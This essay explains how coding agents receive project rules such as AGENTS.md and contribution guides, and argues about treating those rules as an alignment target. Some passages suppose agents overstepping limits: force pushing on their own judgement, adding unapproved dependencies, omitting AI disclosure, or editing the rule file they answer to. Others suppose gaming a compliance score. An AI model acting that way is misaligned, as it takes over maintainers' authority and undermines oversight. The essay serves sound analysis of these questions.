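# Project rules as what coding and workflow agents answer to

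## A project's written rules and how an agent receives them

Project rules are the written requirements, prohibitions and permissions that a project has adopted for the work done in it. In software, they cover matters such as how to format code, which tests to run before a change and who may add a new component. In office work, they include a company's procedures for refunds or contracts. AI agents now do a good deal of this work, often in projects whose rules are older than the agents. One can therefore judge an agent by whether it followed the project's rules as well as by whether it did what its user wanted. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has often aimed at broader targets, such as a user's preferences or human values in general. Project rules are much narrower in scope and are already written down.

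A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and documents, along with the history of changes to them. A commit is one recorded change in that history. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into the project, which other people can review first. A maintainer is someone with the right to accept or refuse such proposals. A coding agent is a program built around a language model that takes a task in plain language, then reads and edits the repository's files and runs commands and tests to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two of the best known.

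### Four kinds of document

An *agent instruction file* is a text file in a repository that an agent's software loads at the start of a session. A project's maintainers write it for agents, sometimes with an agent's help. Most agents now accept the AGENTS.md format. On the AGENTS.md website, its makers describe it as a README for agents (a README is the page that introduces a project to human visitors) and recommend it for build steps, tests and conventions that would clutter the human document. In their sample files, one line requires single quotes and no semicolons, and another requires running the style checker and the tests before every commit. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but recent versions load AGENTS.md by default if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Cursor and Windsurf, code editors built around AI, keep rule files in their own folders. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI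 IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such editors insert the relevant rules into the model's context when a developer writes to the assistant.

Maintainers write *contribution guidelines*, usually in a file named CONTRIBUTING.md, for people who want to submit a change. The guidelines explain how to propose one, what a pull request must contain and, in some projects, whether and how contributors may use AI.

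*Style rules* set how code should look and read, such as its indentation, names, and the order of sections in a file. A team may write them as a guide for its programmers or as settings for a linter, a program that checks code against them and lists violations, even if nobody has read the rules.

An *architectural decision record* is a short document that engineers write for colleagues who will work on the code later. In it, they describe a design decision they made, along with its context, status and consequences.

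The boundaries between these documents are loose. Anthropic suggests putting both coding standards and architectural decisions in CLAUDE.md, so a rule about new components might appear in three places. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners, who rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the 7,310 rules the researchers extracted from 83 open-source projects were mostly low-level constraints on workflow and formatting. Yet in *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 67.7% of the instruction files they classified covered architecture. The two findings are consistent if projects mostly describe their architecture to the agent and seldom say which changes to that architecture are forbidden, though neither study set out to test that.

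### What the model receives first

A model works from a text called its context, which is empty at the start of each session. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles this context, runs the model's tools and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, until the model replies without a tool call. Apart from what the model retained from training, a written rule can guide its choices only if it is in this prompt.

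Every message in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists the roles in falling order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex CLI opens a session with these items:

1. the system message, the definitions of the available tools and the base instructions for the model;
2. a developer message about permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command;
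3. a second developer message, if the person running the agent has configured one;
4. a user message with the contents of the instruction files;
5. a user message that gives the working directory and the type of command line;
6. the user request, meaning what the person running the agent asks for in the current session.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report the wording that surrounds the instruction files. Codex CLI puts the text in a user message, inside a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS, under the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the project's path. Claude Code also uses a user message, directly after its system prompt, but with a more forceful preamble. After introducing the codebase and user instructions and directing the model to adhere to them, the preamble continues: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and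 you MUST follow them exactly as written." Both tools place the developer's personal file, which applies to every project on that developer's machine, before the project's file.

Anthropic confirms in its documentation that CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt. It also warns that Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. The preamble, even with its capitals, is therefore an attempt to influence the model that may not succeed. For a rule that must hold whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends either a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point such as before every commit, or a permission setting that blocks the action.

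Which files get into the opening message depends on the tool and on the folder where the session starts. Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files from the starting folder and every folder above it, outermost first. It adds a file from a subfolder only once the agent reads or edits something there. Codex CLI, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, takes the personal file and then checks each folder from the project's root down to the starting folder. It includes at most one file per folder and stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Two people with the same repository can therefore give their agents different rules, and a rule past the size limit is missing from the opening message. Anyone measuring how often agents follow project rules has to check first that the rule was in the prompt.

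### What arrives only as tool output

Contribution guidelines, decision records, prose style guides and the code itself are not automatically included in the opening prompt. When Codex CLI looks for instructions, it ignores any filename that is not on its list. The agent sees the contents of CONTRIBUTING.md only if it opens the file, and the text then arrives as tool output, in the same form as a directory listing or a failed test. A linter is a partial exception, because running it returns violations as tool output even if the agent never opens its settings. The makers of AGENTS.md say that an agent will try to run the checks listed in the instruction file and fix any failures before it finishes.

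The channel matters because, as Xu and Wu explain, developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. This training protects against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants a command in a web page or file that the agent will read. It also means that the same sentence should carry more weight in AGENTS.md than in CONTRIBUTING.md. The contribution guide is still useful because, as Xu and Wu note, agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter.

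A project can also include a document in the opening prompt. In a CLAUDE.md, an @ sign followed by a path makes the harness load the whole file at launch, and Anthropic gives a README and a workflow guide as examples. OpenAI's Codex CLI lets users add a filename such as TEAM_GUIDE.md to the list of files that count as instructions. A sentence telling the agent to read the contribution guide doesn't load it, so the agent still has to open the file itself.

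In both tools, the project's instruction files and the user's request reach the model as user messages, so the message role alone does not determine which should prevail when they conflict.

### What projects put in the files

Agent instruction files were common by late 2026. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, searched the public repositories on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, on 27 November. The search found 719,000 with an AGENTS.md file at the top level, excluding forks (copies of other projects) and archived projects.

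*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories as they stood in October. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the top level. When a repository had both, Zarzycki treated them as one instruction set. Language models split the text into 341,852 statements and classified them. The main figures come from a sample of 992 repositories that a stronger model coded. At least one rule appears in 98.2% of the instruction sets. In the average repository, 52.6% of the statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions of the project, and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other files.

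Thus, only about half of an instruction file consists of rules. The harness doesn't separate them from the rest, so an agent receives an old description of the code in the same message, and under the same preamble, as a prohibition.

Code conventions are the most common subject of rules, with at least one rule in 74.4% of repositories, followed by building and delivery (72.6%) and the agent's own workflow (67.3%). Particular requirements are less widely shared, and the most common specific subject, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in 49.7% of repositories. Although 77.8% of instruction sets forbid something, prohibitions make up on average 15.8% of a repository's directives, the statements that require, forbid or permit something. Most directives (74.0%) include no reason.

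The figures on subject matter are less reliable than the split between rules and descriptions. Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. These codes matched the models' on 82–83% of the choices between rule and description, excluding references, but on only 43–50% of the subject areas.

### An invented example: the payments library

Consider an invented project, a library that other programs use to take payments. Its AGENTS.md contains four rules:

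1. Store amounts as integer cents.
2. Add no new dependency without a decision record.
3. Run the full tests before committing.
4. Disclose AI assistance in pull requests.

Under the first rule, the library stores $19.99 as the whole number 1999. The usual number format for decimals can only approximate most fractions of a dollar, and in a long calculation the errors can add up to a wrong cent. A "dependency" in the second rule is outside code that the library needs to run.

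Rules like these exist in real projects or in the makers' samples. Xu and Wu include how to store money among the 16 kinds of convention in their experiment, and OpenAI's sample personal file has a line about asking for confirmation before adding a production dependency.

The invented library also has a decision record explaining why the team chose integer cents, and a CONTRIBUTING.md that specifies the wording of the disclosure and where it goes in the pull request. A linter checks formatting but not amounts.

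Suppose a developer starts an agent and asks it to add partial refunds. The harness places the four rules in the prompt as a user message before the request. When the agent opens the existing refund code, the tool output includes a field named `amount_cents`, which is consistent with the first rule. The decision record is in a documentation folder that the task gives the agent no particular reason to open, so the agent can write correct refund code without receiving the team's reasons for using integer cents. When the agent prepares the pull request, its prompt already includes the duty to disclose, but it has the prescribed wording only if it has opened CONTRIBUTING.md.

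## What it means for an agent to answer to project rules

An agent can treat a project rule as the goal of its work, as a limit on how it reaches some other goal, or as evidence of what the people behind the project want. In most tasks, all three approaches lead to the same code, but they diverge when a rule conflicts with the request.

### Target, constraint or evidence

If the rules are the *target*, good work is work that satisfies them, and the user request is only the starting point. This describes some tasks exactly, such as when a developer asks an agent to make a file conform to the style guide and the agent has finished once it does. Researchers who measure compliance also treat the rules as the target when scoring. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-CC, a benchmark built from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects.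 For each rule, a small program inspects what the agent did and returns satisfied, violated or not applicable. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied, and whether the code works is scored separately. This rate would be a poor goal for an agent, because an agent that had satisfied three of four applicable rules could raise its rate from 75% to 80% by doing something unnecessary that made a fifth rule apply and then satisfying that rule.

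If the rules are *constraints*, the agent discards every course of action that would break an applicable rule and picks, from the rest, the one that best fulfils the user request. With the three-way scoring of Dang and colleagues as notation, this becomes:

$$a^{*} \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \; q(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_k(a) \neq 0 \ \text{ for every rule } k$$

*A* is the set of courses of action open to the agent, and *q(a)* measures how well *a* fulfils the request. The value of *f<sub>k</sub>(a)* is 1 if *a* satisfies rule *k*, 0 if it violates the rule, and ⊥ if the rule doesn't apply. A course of action includes the steps as well as the result. If two agents submit identical code but only one ran the tests before committing, only that one has complied with a rule requiring it. No gain in *q* justifies a violation. Stopping to report that the request can't be met within the rules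 is also a course of action, so the agent nearly always has an option that complies.

If the rules are *evidence*, the agent treats them as information about what the maintainers or the user want, and acts on its best estimate of that. A written rule is usually strong evidence, because someone bothered to write it down. Other evidence, such as recent commits that don't follow the rule, can outweigh it.

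The payments library's second rule, which allows no new dependency without a decision record, shows how the three differ. Suppose the user asks for refund calls that retry after a network failure, with sensible delays between attempts. A small outside package does this well, and writing the code by hand would take about forty lines. Only a maintainer can approve a decision record, and no maintainer is available. The commit history shows that the maintainers merged two similar packages last month without a decision record.

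- With the rules as its target, the agent can stop at the first version that breaks none of them, perhaps a single retry after one second. None of the four rules concerns the quality of retries.
- With the rules as constraints, the agent writes the forty lines by hand, with proper delays.
- With the rules as evidence, the agent may add the package without a record, because last month's merges suggest that the maintainers don't want one for packages this small.

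The agent that weighs evidence may have correctly inferred what the maintainers want, or it may have copied two oversights they regret. A reviewer can check the other two agents against the text of the rule, but to check this one, the reviewer would also need to know what evidence it used and how it weighed that evidence.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, and that a system serving someone in a particular task or role should be aligned with the standards appropriate to that role. It applies this view to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's outputs. These people usually judge whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their choices are data from which the model learns those standards. On this account preferences are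 evidence about norms, whereas an agent that reads rules as evidence of wishes is inferring preferences from norms.

The difference would matter in the payments library. A maintainer in a hurry may want the package added today and still believe that the project's norms require a record. An agent that estimates the maintainer's wishes would add the package, while one that estimates the project's norms would not. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards an agent follows, whereas one maintainer can write an AGENTS.md alone. Their argument therefore supports answering to a project's norms more directly than answering to its written rules.

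### The user's words, the user's intent, the organisation's goals and the outcome

An agent could answer to several things besides the rules. The table lists four of them, each with an invented case from the payments library in which following it breaks a rule.

| What the agent answers to | What counts as good work | A case that breaks a project rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Doing what the request literally asks | The user types "commit this now" before the full tests have run, and the agent commits. |
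| The user's intent | Achieving what the user is after, stated or not | The user evidently hopes to pass the work off as unaided, and the agent leaves out the AI disclosure. |
| The organisation's goals | Advancing what the company or project is trying to achieve | The company wants a new payment provider live this week, and the agent adds the provider's package without a decision record. |
| The outcome | Producing a good result, by whatever route | The agent stores amounts in an exact decimal format. Every refund is correct and the tests pass, but the amounts are not integer cents. |

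Dang and colleagues give a real case of the last kind, from a run on Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent's patch passed the full test suite, but it used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs` for tests that compare a value with true or false. `assertTrue` also accepts other values that Python counts as true, such as a non-empty list. The value in this patch could only be exactly true or false, so both checks would have caught the same errors. A benchmark that only runs tests would have given the patch a full score despite the broken rule.

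The organisation's goals are harder to separate from the rules, because a company adopts rules partly to serve its goals. In the payment provider case, the company's decision to launch this week conflicts with its decision to record every new dependency. Settling that conflict requires *standing*, meaning the authority within the project to set, change or waive the rule. An agent that adds the package because the launch seems more important has settled the conflict itself.

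If project rules are only evidence of what the user wants, the agent weighs them with its other evidence of the user's intent, and they don't belong in this comparison as a separate item. An agent answers to project rules as well as to its user only if the rules have some force of their own, as a target or as constraints.

### Commands, prohibitions, permissions, preferences and descriptions

How much force a rule should have also depends on the kind of sentence that states it. Django's *Committing code*, the page on how changes enter that project, contains several kinds within a few paragraphs.

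A *command* requires an action on certain occasions. Django's contributors must write commit messages in the past tense and end the subject line (the first line) with a period, so an agent must do both at every commit. Dang and colleagues split each rule into a precondition that identifies the occasions and a post-condition that tests what happened on them. Testing can take some interpretation even when the command is short. Their program for Django's past-tense rule checks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with the researchers' reading on 3,647 of 3,661 commits, after they excluded verbs such as "set" that look the same in both tenses.

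An agent complies with a *prohibition* by not doing something, so compliance may leave no trace. Contributors to SymPy, a mathematics library, must run tests through the project's own wrapper instead of calling the pytest program directly. The SWE-CC check for this rule can only find violations, and a run that never calls pytest directly counts as "not applicable" rather than "satisfied". Prohibitions can have exceptions. Django forbids force pushing, which overwrites the published history of the code, except when it is unavoidable, for instance for security reasons. Even then, the contributor must discuss it with the team first. An agent breaks this rule if it decides on its own that its case is exceptional and force pushes.

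A *permission* lifts a prohibition for certain people or situations. Django's committers may not revert another author's changes without that author's agreement, but the maintainer of a release branch may revert a commit that breaks the branch. An agent doesn't break a rule by leaving a permission unused, but it can break one by using a permission given to someone else, for example by reverting such a commit while working for an ordinary contributor.

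A *preference* is a rule that an agent should weigh against any reasons for departing from it. Django's page sets a maximum of 72 characters for lines in a commit message and then calls the limits soft. SymPy's documentation specifies a first line of 71 characters or less, which Dang and colleagues class as mandatory. The two sentences look alike but differ in their surrounding text. Dang and colleagues repeatedly found that near-identical clauses received different levels depending on whether the nearby text allowed deviation. They wrote no checks for the 166 rules they classed as recommendations.

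Agent instruction files often leave this distinction unclear. Zarzycki found that their most common form of directive is a plain imperative, with no "must" or "prefer" to mark its strength. Treating such a sentence as a command seems the safer default, because ignoring a real command can get the whole pull request rejected, whereas obeying a preference too strictly is usually just inconvenient.

The last kind is a *description of the code phrased as a command*. Suppose the payments library's file also had the line "Use the rounding helper in money/rounding.py". This line is an instruction, but it also claims that the helper exists and is in that file. If someone has since moved the helper, the agent can't follow the line literally. It could create a new file at the old path, which would match the wording but leave the library with two helpers. The sensible way to comply is to check the claim,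 find the helper and use it from its current location. Xu and Wu tested what agents do when such claims are false.

Such mixed sentences are common, and they are hard to sort. When coding by hand, Zarzycki rarely used the category for references, because a single line often describes, refers and instructs at once. Dang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with documentation that lists the parts of an interface. They treated the list as description and extracted from it the single rule that a new implementation must provide those parts.

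Some parts of an instruction file are best read as constraints and others as evidence. Commands and prohibitions work well as constraints. A preference is more like evidence because other considerations can outweigh it. A description is evidence about the code, and the agent can check it against the code. Yet Claude Code's preamble includes an instruction for the model to follow the whole file exactly.

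### Issue numbers in Django and Flask

This target can differ even between two Python web frameworks. Dang and colleagues report that Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. An issue is a numbered report of a bug or a request, which Django calls a ticket.

Django requires a commit message to begin with "Fixed #" and the ticket's number if the commit closes a ticket, and to include "Refs #" and the number if it only refers to one. The maintainers explain that they have set up Trac, their ticket tracker, to close the ticket automatically and post the commit message there. Flask's contributors follow *Creating a Pull Request* (available in a mirrored copy), which asks them to leave issue numbers out of commit messages because the numbers make GitHub's pages noisy and hard to follow. They put the number in the text of the pull request instead, as in "fixes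 #123", which closes the issue along with the pull request.

Both projects want the issue closed without extra work, but their tools lead them to put the issue number in different places. An agent that followed one habit for all commit messages would be wrong in one of the two projects, however well it understood the purpose. A compliance test written from habit would have the same problem. Dang and colleagues observe that most projects want commit subjects in the imperative and without a final period, so a test based on that convention would mark Django's contributors wrong for following Django's rule.

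For an agent, the Flask half of this pair is partly hypothetical because, according to the same Flask guide, maintainers immediately close AI-generated pull requests, whatever their quality. An agent following all of Flask's rules would have to leave out the issue number and also not submit the pull request.

It is less clear how typical the pair is. Dang and colleagues found that only 12 of their 823 rules (1.5%) had a similar rule in another project, and they conclude that governance is strictly project-specific. But they measured similarity by dividing the number of content words two rules share by the number that appear in either, with a threshold of 0.6. Rules that require the same thing in different words would not count as similar, so the figure probably understates the overlap. Guidelines on testing and code quality appear in all 12 projects. Zarzycki's counts also suggest that projects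 rarely have directly opposing rules. Among instruction files with rules on commit messages, 11.4% require a reference to an issue or pull request and 1.7% prohibit one, while 36.7% require the same published format, Conventional Commits. These counts come from the weaker of his models, without correction. An agent can expect much to carry over between projects, but it can't tell which parts will without reading the rules.

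### What the rules cover and what lies outside them

A project's rules are a *bounded target* because they apply only to one project or role and only to the matters they cover. A line in a developer's personal instruction file is not a project rule, even though the harness puts it in the same prompt as the project's rules. Some rules apply only to certain people. Django, for example, lets only people with merge rights backport a fix, which means copying it into an older release.

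An agent answers for only part of what is in the project folder. Under the SWE-CC checks, it is responsible for formatting only on the lines it changed. If it edits a function, it is also responsible for keeping that function's documentation consistent with the code, but not for prose it didn't write. Without such a limit, an agent asked for a one-line fix would be responsible for every violation earlier contributors left.

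Project rules also change, so an agent has to answer to the ones in force when it does the work. Flask's older contribution guide asked for a phrase such as "Fixes #123" in the commit message, which its maintainers now forbid. A model that learned Flask's conventions from old commits could break the current rule by following those conventions.

The rules apply only to the subjects their text covers. The payments library, for example, has no rule on how fast a refund should be or how an error message should read. The request decides such matters on the constraint reading. The target reading leaves them undecided, so it suits only tasks that the rules cover completely.

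General legal and ethical limits fall outside the target but still bind the agent. In the formula, they restrict *A*, the set of courses of action open to the agent, before any project rule narrows it further. A project can add to these limits but can't waive them, so an agent would have no duty to obey a line in AGENTS.md that required it to hide a data leak from customers. Sometimes a project rule restates part of such a limit. For example, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, requires imported code to have a compatible licence, but deleting that sentence from its guide would not change anyone's copyright.

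Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include some of this in the role itself. Their ideal assistant respects the values of people other than its user and might refuse when asked to harm them directly. The payments library's four rules include nothing like this. An agent could follow all four and still write code that charges every customer twice, as long as it stored both charges as integer cents, added no dependency, ran the full tests before committing and disclosed its part in the pull request.

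## The argument for narrowing alignment to project rules

The case for treating project rules as an agent's alignment target has five premises:

1. An agent doing a task fills a role, and roles have their own standards.
2. Written rules are more determinate than preferences or good outcomes.
3. People who bear the consequences adopted the rules, so the rules don't reflect only the wishes of whoever runs the agent.
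4. Other people can check whether the agent complied, and can correct errors.
5. An agent with a bounded target has less room to pursue open-ended aims.

If all five hold, developers should align an agent working in a project with that project's rules, rather than with the user's preferences or with human values at large. This argument is a reconstruction that draws mostly on work about AI systems in general, and applying it to a repository is a further step.

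### Earlier proposals for a narrower target

In value learning, an AI system uses people's words and actions to infer what they want. Christiano (2015), in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, described two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner would learn a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person had died. A narrow learner would learn only what the person is trying to do now, such as fix a particular bug without introducing new problems.

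Christiano thought the ambitious version was very hard because it has to settle questions on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The narrow version looked tractable but might not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people would eventually want to use those plans. He argued that narrow help might go further than it seems to, since people could use it to stay in control of their AI systems, deliberate with fewer errors and build up sophisticated plans. He expected it to simplify the problem of controlling AI significantly, though he said nobody yet understood the relationship very well.

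Another proposal was to teach AI systems to infer and follow the norms of human groups, much as children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Unlike values, norms mostly rule out certain actions and leave the rest open, so there is no single best way to comply. They also belong to a group, which has already partly reconciled its members' interests. Drivers, for example, need a convention about which side of the road to use, even if none of them cares which side it is. People are fairly good at learning norms, whereas hardly anyone could state their own values in full. Supporters hoped only that following norms would be enough to avoid catastrophe while humans continued to direct events.

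Project rules are an even narrower target. A norm-following system has to infer most norms from behaviour, but an agent can read project rules in AGENTS.md. This avoids a difficult inference, but the agent misses the project's unwritten practices.

### 1. A task gives the agent a role, and the role has standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold this premise, partly because a person's preferences don't form a single set that an AI system could aim at. Preferences change as people learn, vary with context and depend on other people's preferences and on social norms. Someone has to decide which version counts, and the preferences alone aren't enough to decide it. Aligning AI with what is morally right avoids this problem, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it too abstract to put into practice. The standards of a role are more specific, and for a general-purpose assistant they come from the ideal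 of a good assistant.

Narrowing alignment to project rules requires the further premises that an agent changing a repository acts as a contributor and that the project's written rules state part of what contributors owe the project.

However, a coding agent is both a contributor to the project and an assistant to the developer who started the agent, and it usually runs on a general-purpose model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that respects the user's autonomy and understands the values behind the user's requests, and their description doesn't mention commit messages. An opponent could therefore accept the premise and conclude that the agent should answer to the developer.

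An accountant works for a client but prepares the accounts according to accounting standards, and ignoring those standards would not serve the client better. Similarly, a good assistant to someone contributing to Django produces a change that Django's maintainers can accept. This analogy works for contributions, but not for a developer who copies an open-source library for private use and never sends anything back. The original project's AGENTS.md comes with the copy, and the harness still loads it, but the agent has no role in that project. The agent has reason to follow its rules only if the developer wants to keep them.

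### 2. Written rules are more determinate than preferences or outcomes

A target is determinate if competent people who know the facts would agree on whether an action meets it. "Store amounts as integer cents" is quite determinate. "Do what the maintainers would prefer" is less so, and "produce a good outcome for everyone who pays through the library" is even less so. Christiano supports the point about preferences, since he doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of the hard cases, but he doesn't claim that written rules are more determinate.

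The advantage of project rules shrinks in ordinary tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade one value against another, so a single score can represent their preferences. Fixing a bug is probably such a context. The alternative to the project's rules is then what the developer wants from that particular fix, which may be quite clear.

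Rules can also be less definite than they look. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, regard laws and norms that reduce to formal statements as the exception. They point out that deciding whether a vehicle broke even a numerical speed limit may involve asking how good the visibility was and whether children were nearby. They add that the actual rules can easily differ from the announced ones, so agents will often have to learn the rules from practice.

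A defender can reply that a project has someone who can settle doubtful cases. Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's authors, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* that institutions such as law and courts can resolve ambiguity by declaring what is acceptable. A maintainer can do the same for a repository and put the answer in the instruction file, where it will reach every later session. A developer can answer questions too, but only about their own wishes. The premise is therefore strong for formats, names and commands, but weak for a rule like "keep functions simple" or for cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

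### 3. People who bear the consequences adopted the rules

Project rules usually come from maintainers, who have to review, debug and support the agent's work. The person running the agent may never return to the project. An agent that follows the rules takes account of people who are not in the session.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a more demanding version of this premise, in which all relevant stakeholders agree on the standards. They also consider giving more weight to those with more at stake. Copyright holders, for instance, might have a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy them. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the observation that human societies align people's behaviour with shared classifications of what is acceptable, rather than giving everyone the same preferences. Societies reach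 these classifications through formal and informal institutions. A project's process for adopting rules is a small institution of this kind.

But maintainers are only some of the people affected. Merchants and their customers would suffer most if the payments library handled refunds incorrectly, and they had no part in writing its AGENTS.md. A defender can answer that the rules need only represent more of the affected people than the user does. Maintainers also receive the bug reports, which gives them some reason to think about the library's customers.

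That answer is reasonable for a project with several maintainers. If one developer owns the repository, writes the file and runs the agent, the premise adds nothing to the developer's own wishes. The premise is also weak when a rule's author has left and nobody maintains the rule.

### Arbitrary style rules and the silly-rules model

Breaking some rules doesn't seem to hurt anyone. For example, Django requires a period at the end of a commit message's first line. If an agent should follow rules because other people bear the consequences of breaking them, it seems to have no reason to follow this one.

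Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a possible answer. They call a rule *important* if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, however much it means to the group. In one of their examples, men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to help in hunting. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out what each step was for might leave these practices out. Yet the one Awá man who makes his arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

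The researchers built a model to find out what silly rules might do for a group. Each interaction has these steps:

1. Two members of the group meet an outsider in a situation that a rule covers. The rule is silly with probability *d*, which the researchers call the density.
2. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers pay a cost *c* to signal that they will punish.
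3. The outsider follows the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
4. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.

Members can leave the group at any time and receive 0 from then on. Leaving aside the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it as

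$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers the member has met, added to starting values that represent prior belief.

Silly interactions are added to the important ones and don't replace them. At a density of 0.9, each important interaction comes with nine silly ones, which reveal something about the group without putting the member at risk. If signalling is free, the researchers prove that as *d* approaches 1, members do as well as if they knew the share of punishers exactly. In the proof, a member watches $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions before deciding whether to stay, and the expected number of important ones among them is $\sqrt{1-d}$. As density rises, the member therefore learns more while risking less. At a density of 0.99, the member watches ten interactions, with 0.1 important ones expected. At 0.9999, the member watches a hundred,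 with 0.01 expected.

The researchers then added signalling costs and simulated sets of 1,000 groups, each with 100 members, in three situations.

| Situation | Share of punishers | Starting values (α : β) | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident, and the group is sound | 60% | 30 : 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often, because of the signalling costs |
| Members lose confidence, but the group is still sound | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups survive better |
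| Members lose confidence, and punishers really are too few | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, which is better for members because staying now costs them |

In the second situation, about 75% of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed, with an average of 50 members, after a period in which a member could expect 250 important interactions. Both pairs of starting values give an estimate of 0.6, but after meeting one non-punisher, a confident member's estimate falls to 0.59, while an unsure member's falls to 0.40. The unsure member might leave a sound group after one bad experience, unless more evidence arrives quickly and with little loss to the member.

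Arbitrary style rules fit this model only partly, because a rule can be arbitrary without being silly. It makes no difference whether a project chooses single or double quotes, but once it has chosen, consistent code is easier to search and review, so each contributor who conforms gives the others a small direct benefit. The final period Django requires is a better candidate for a silly rule.

Enforcement in software also differs from enforcement in the model, though code review is fairly close. A contributor who sees a reviewer insist on the period can infer that the reviewer will probably insist on tests too. But if a linter reports the missing period, contributors learn nothing about whether people will enforce the rules that a linter can't check. In the model, outsiders comply only when they would face punishment, so their compliance is evidence about the bystander. Like the linter, an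 agent that always complies provides no such evidence. The researchers leave open what happens to a group when many artificial agents ignore its silly rules, or learn and enforce them.

The model has been tested in simulation but not in real projects, and it gives weak support for following a rule that really is pointless. A simpler reason to follow such a rule is that compliance takes the agent almost no effort, and the agent often can't tell a pointless rule from one whose purpose nobody wrote down.

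Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating all rules as equally important. An AI system that does so will ordinarily manage well, but when following every rule is very burdensome, it should keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. An agent that treats every project rule as an absolute constraint cannot do this.

### 4. Other people can check compliance and correct errors

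Anthropic accepts much of this premise, although it prefers judgement to rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It lists several benefits of clear rules: they are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them.

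A reviewer who has the project rule and the agent's change can often see whether the two match. If the rule turns out to be bad, a maintainer can edit one line and later sessions will load the new text, but a maintainer can't edit a model's learned estimate of what people prefer that way.

People may end up caring most about what is easiest to check. Reviewers may notice a missing period before they notice that a refund function is impossible to understand, and maintainers may come to favour rules that a program can test. Checking compliance also does not show whether a rule is any good. An agent that follows a bad rule passes the check, even though breaking the rule might at least have started a discussion.

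These are reasons not to rely on compliance checks alone, and a project can still have people read the code. An agent can also follow a rule while telling the maintainers that it seems mistaken. The premise then holds for the rules that someone can check, and how many there are is an empirical question.

### 5. A bounded target leaves less room for open-ended aims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a version of this premise about bounded, tool-like systems. They accept that such a system can do harm if it has learned the wrong reward, but argue that it won't reliably cause unintended effects far from its task. The corresponding claim about a coding agent is that adding partial refunds under four project rules gives it little reason to make plans for the rest of the company.

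An agent that aims at a person's preferences may also be able to change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this for personal assistants. Each simulated assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards it. When this pull was strong and fixed, it could hold users to values that no longer suited their circumstances. Conversations with a user don't change the text of a project rule, but the text also stays the same when circumstances change, until someone edits it. An agent that is allowed to edit AGENTS.md can change the rules it is supposed to follow.

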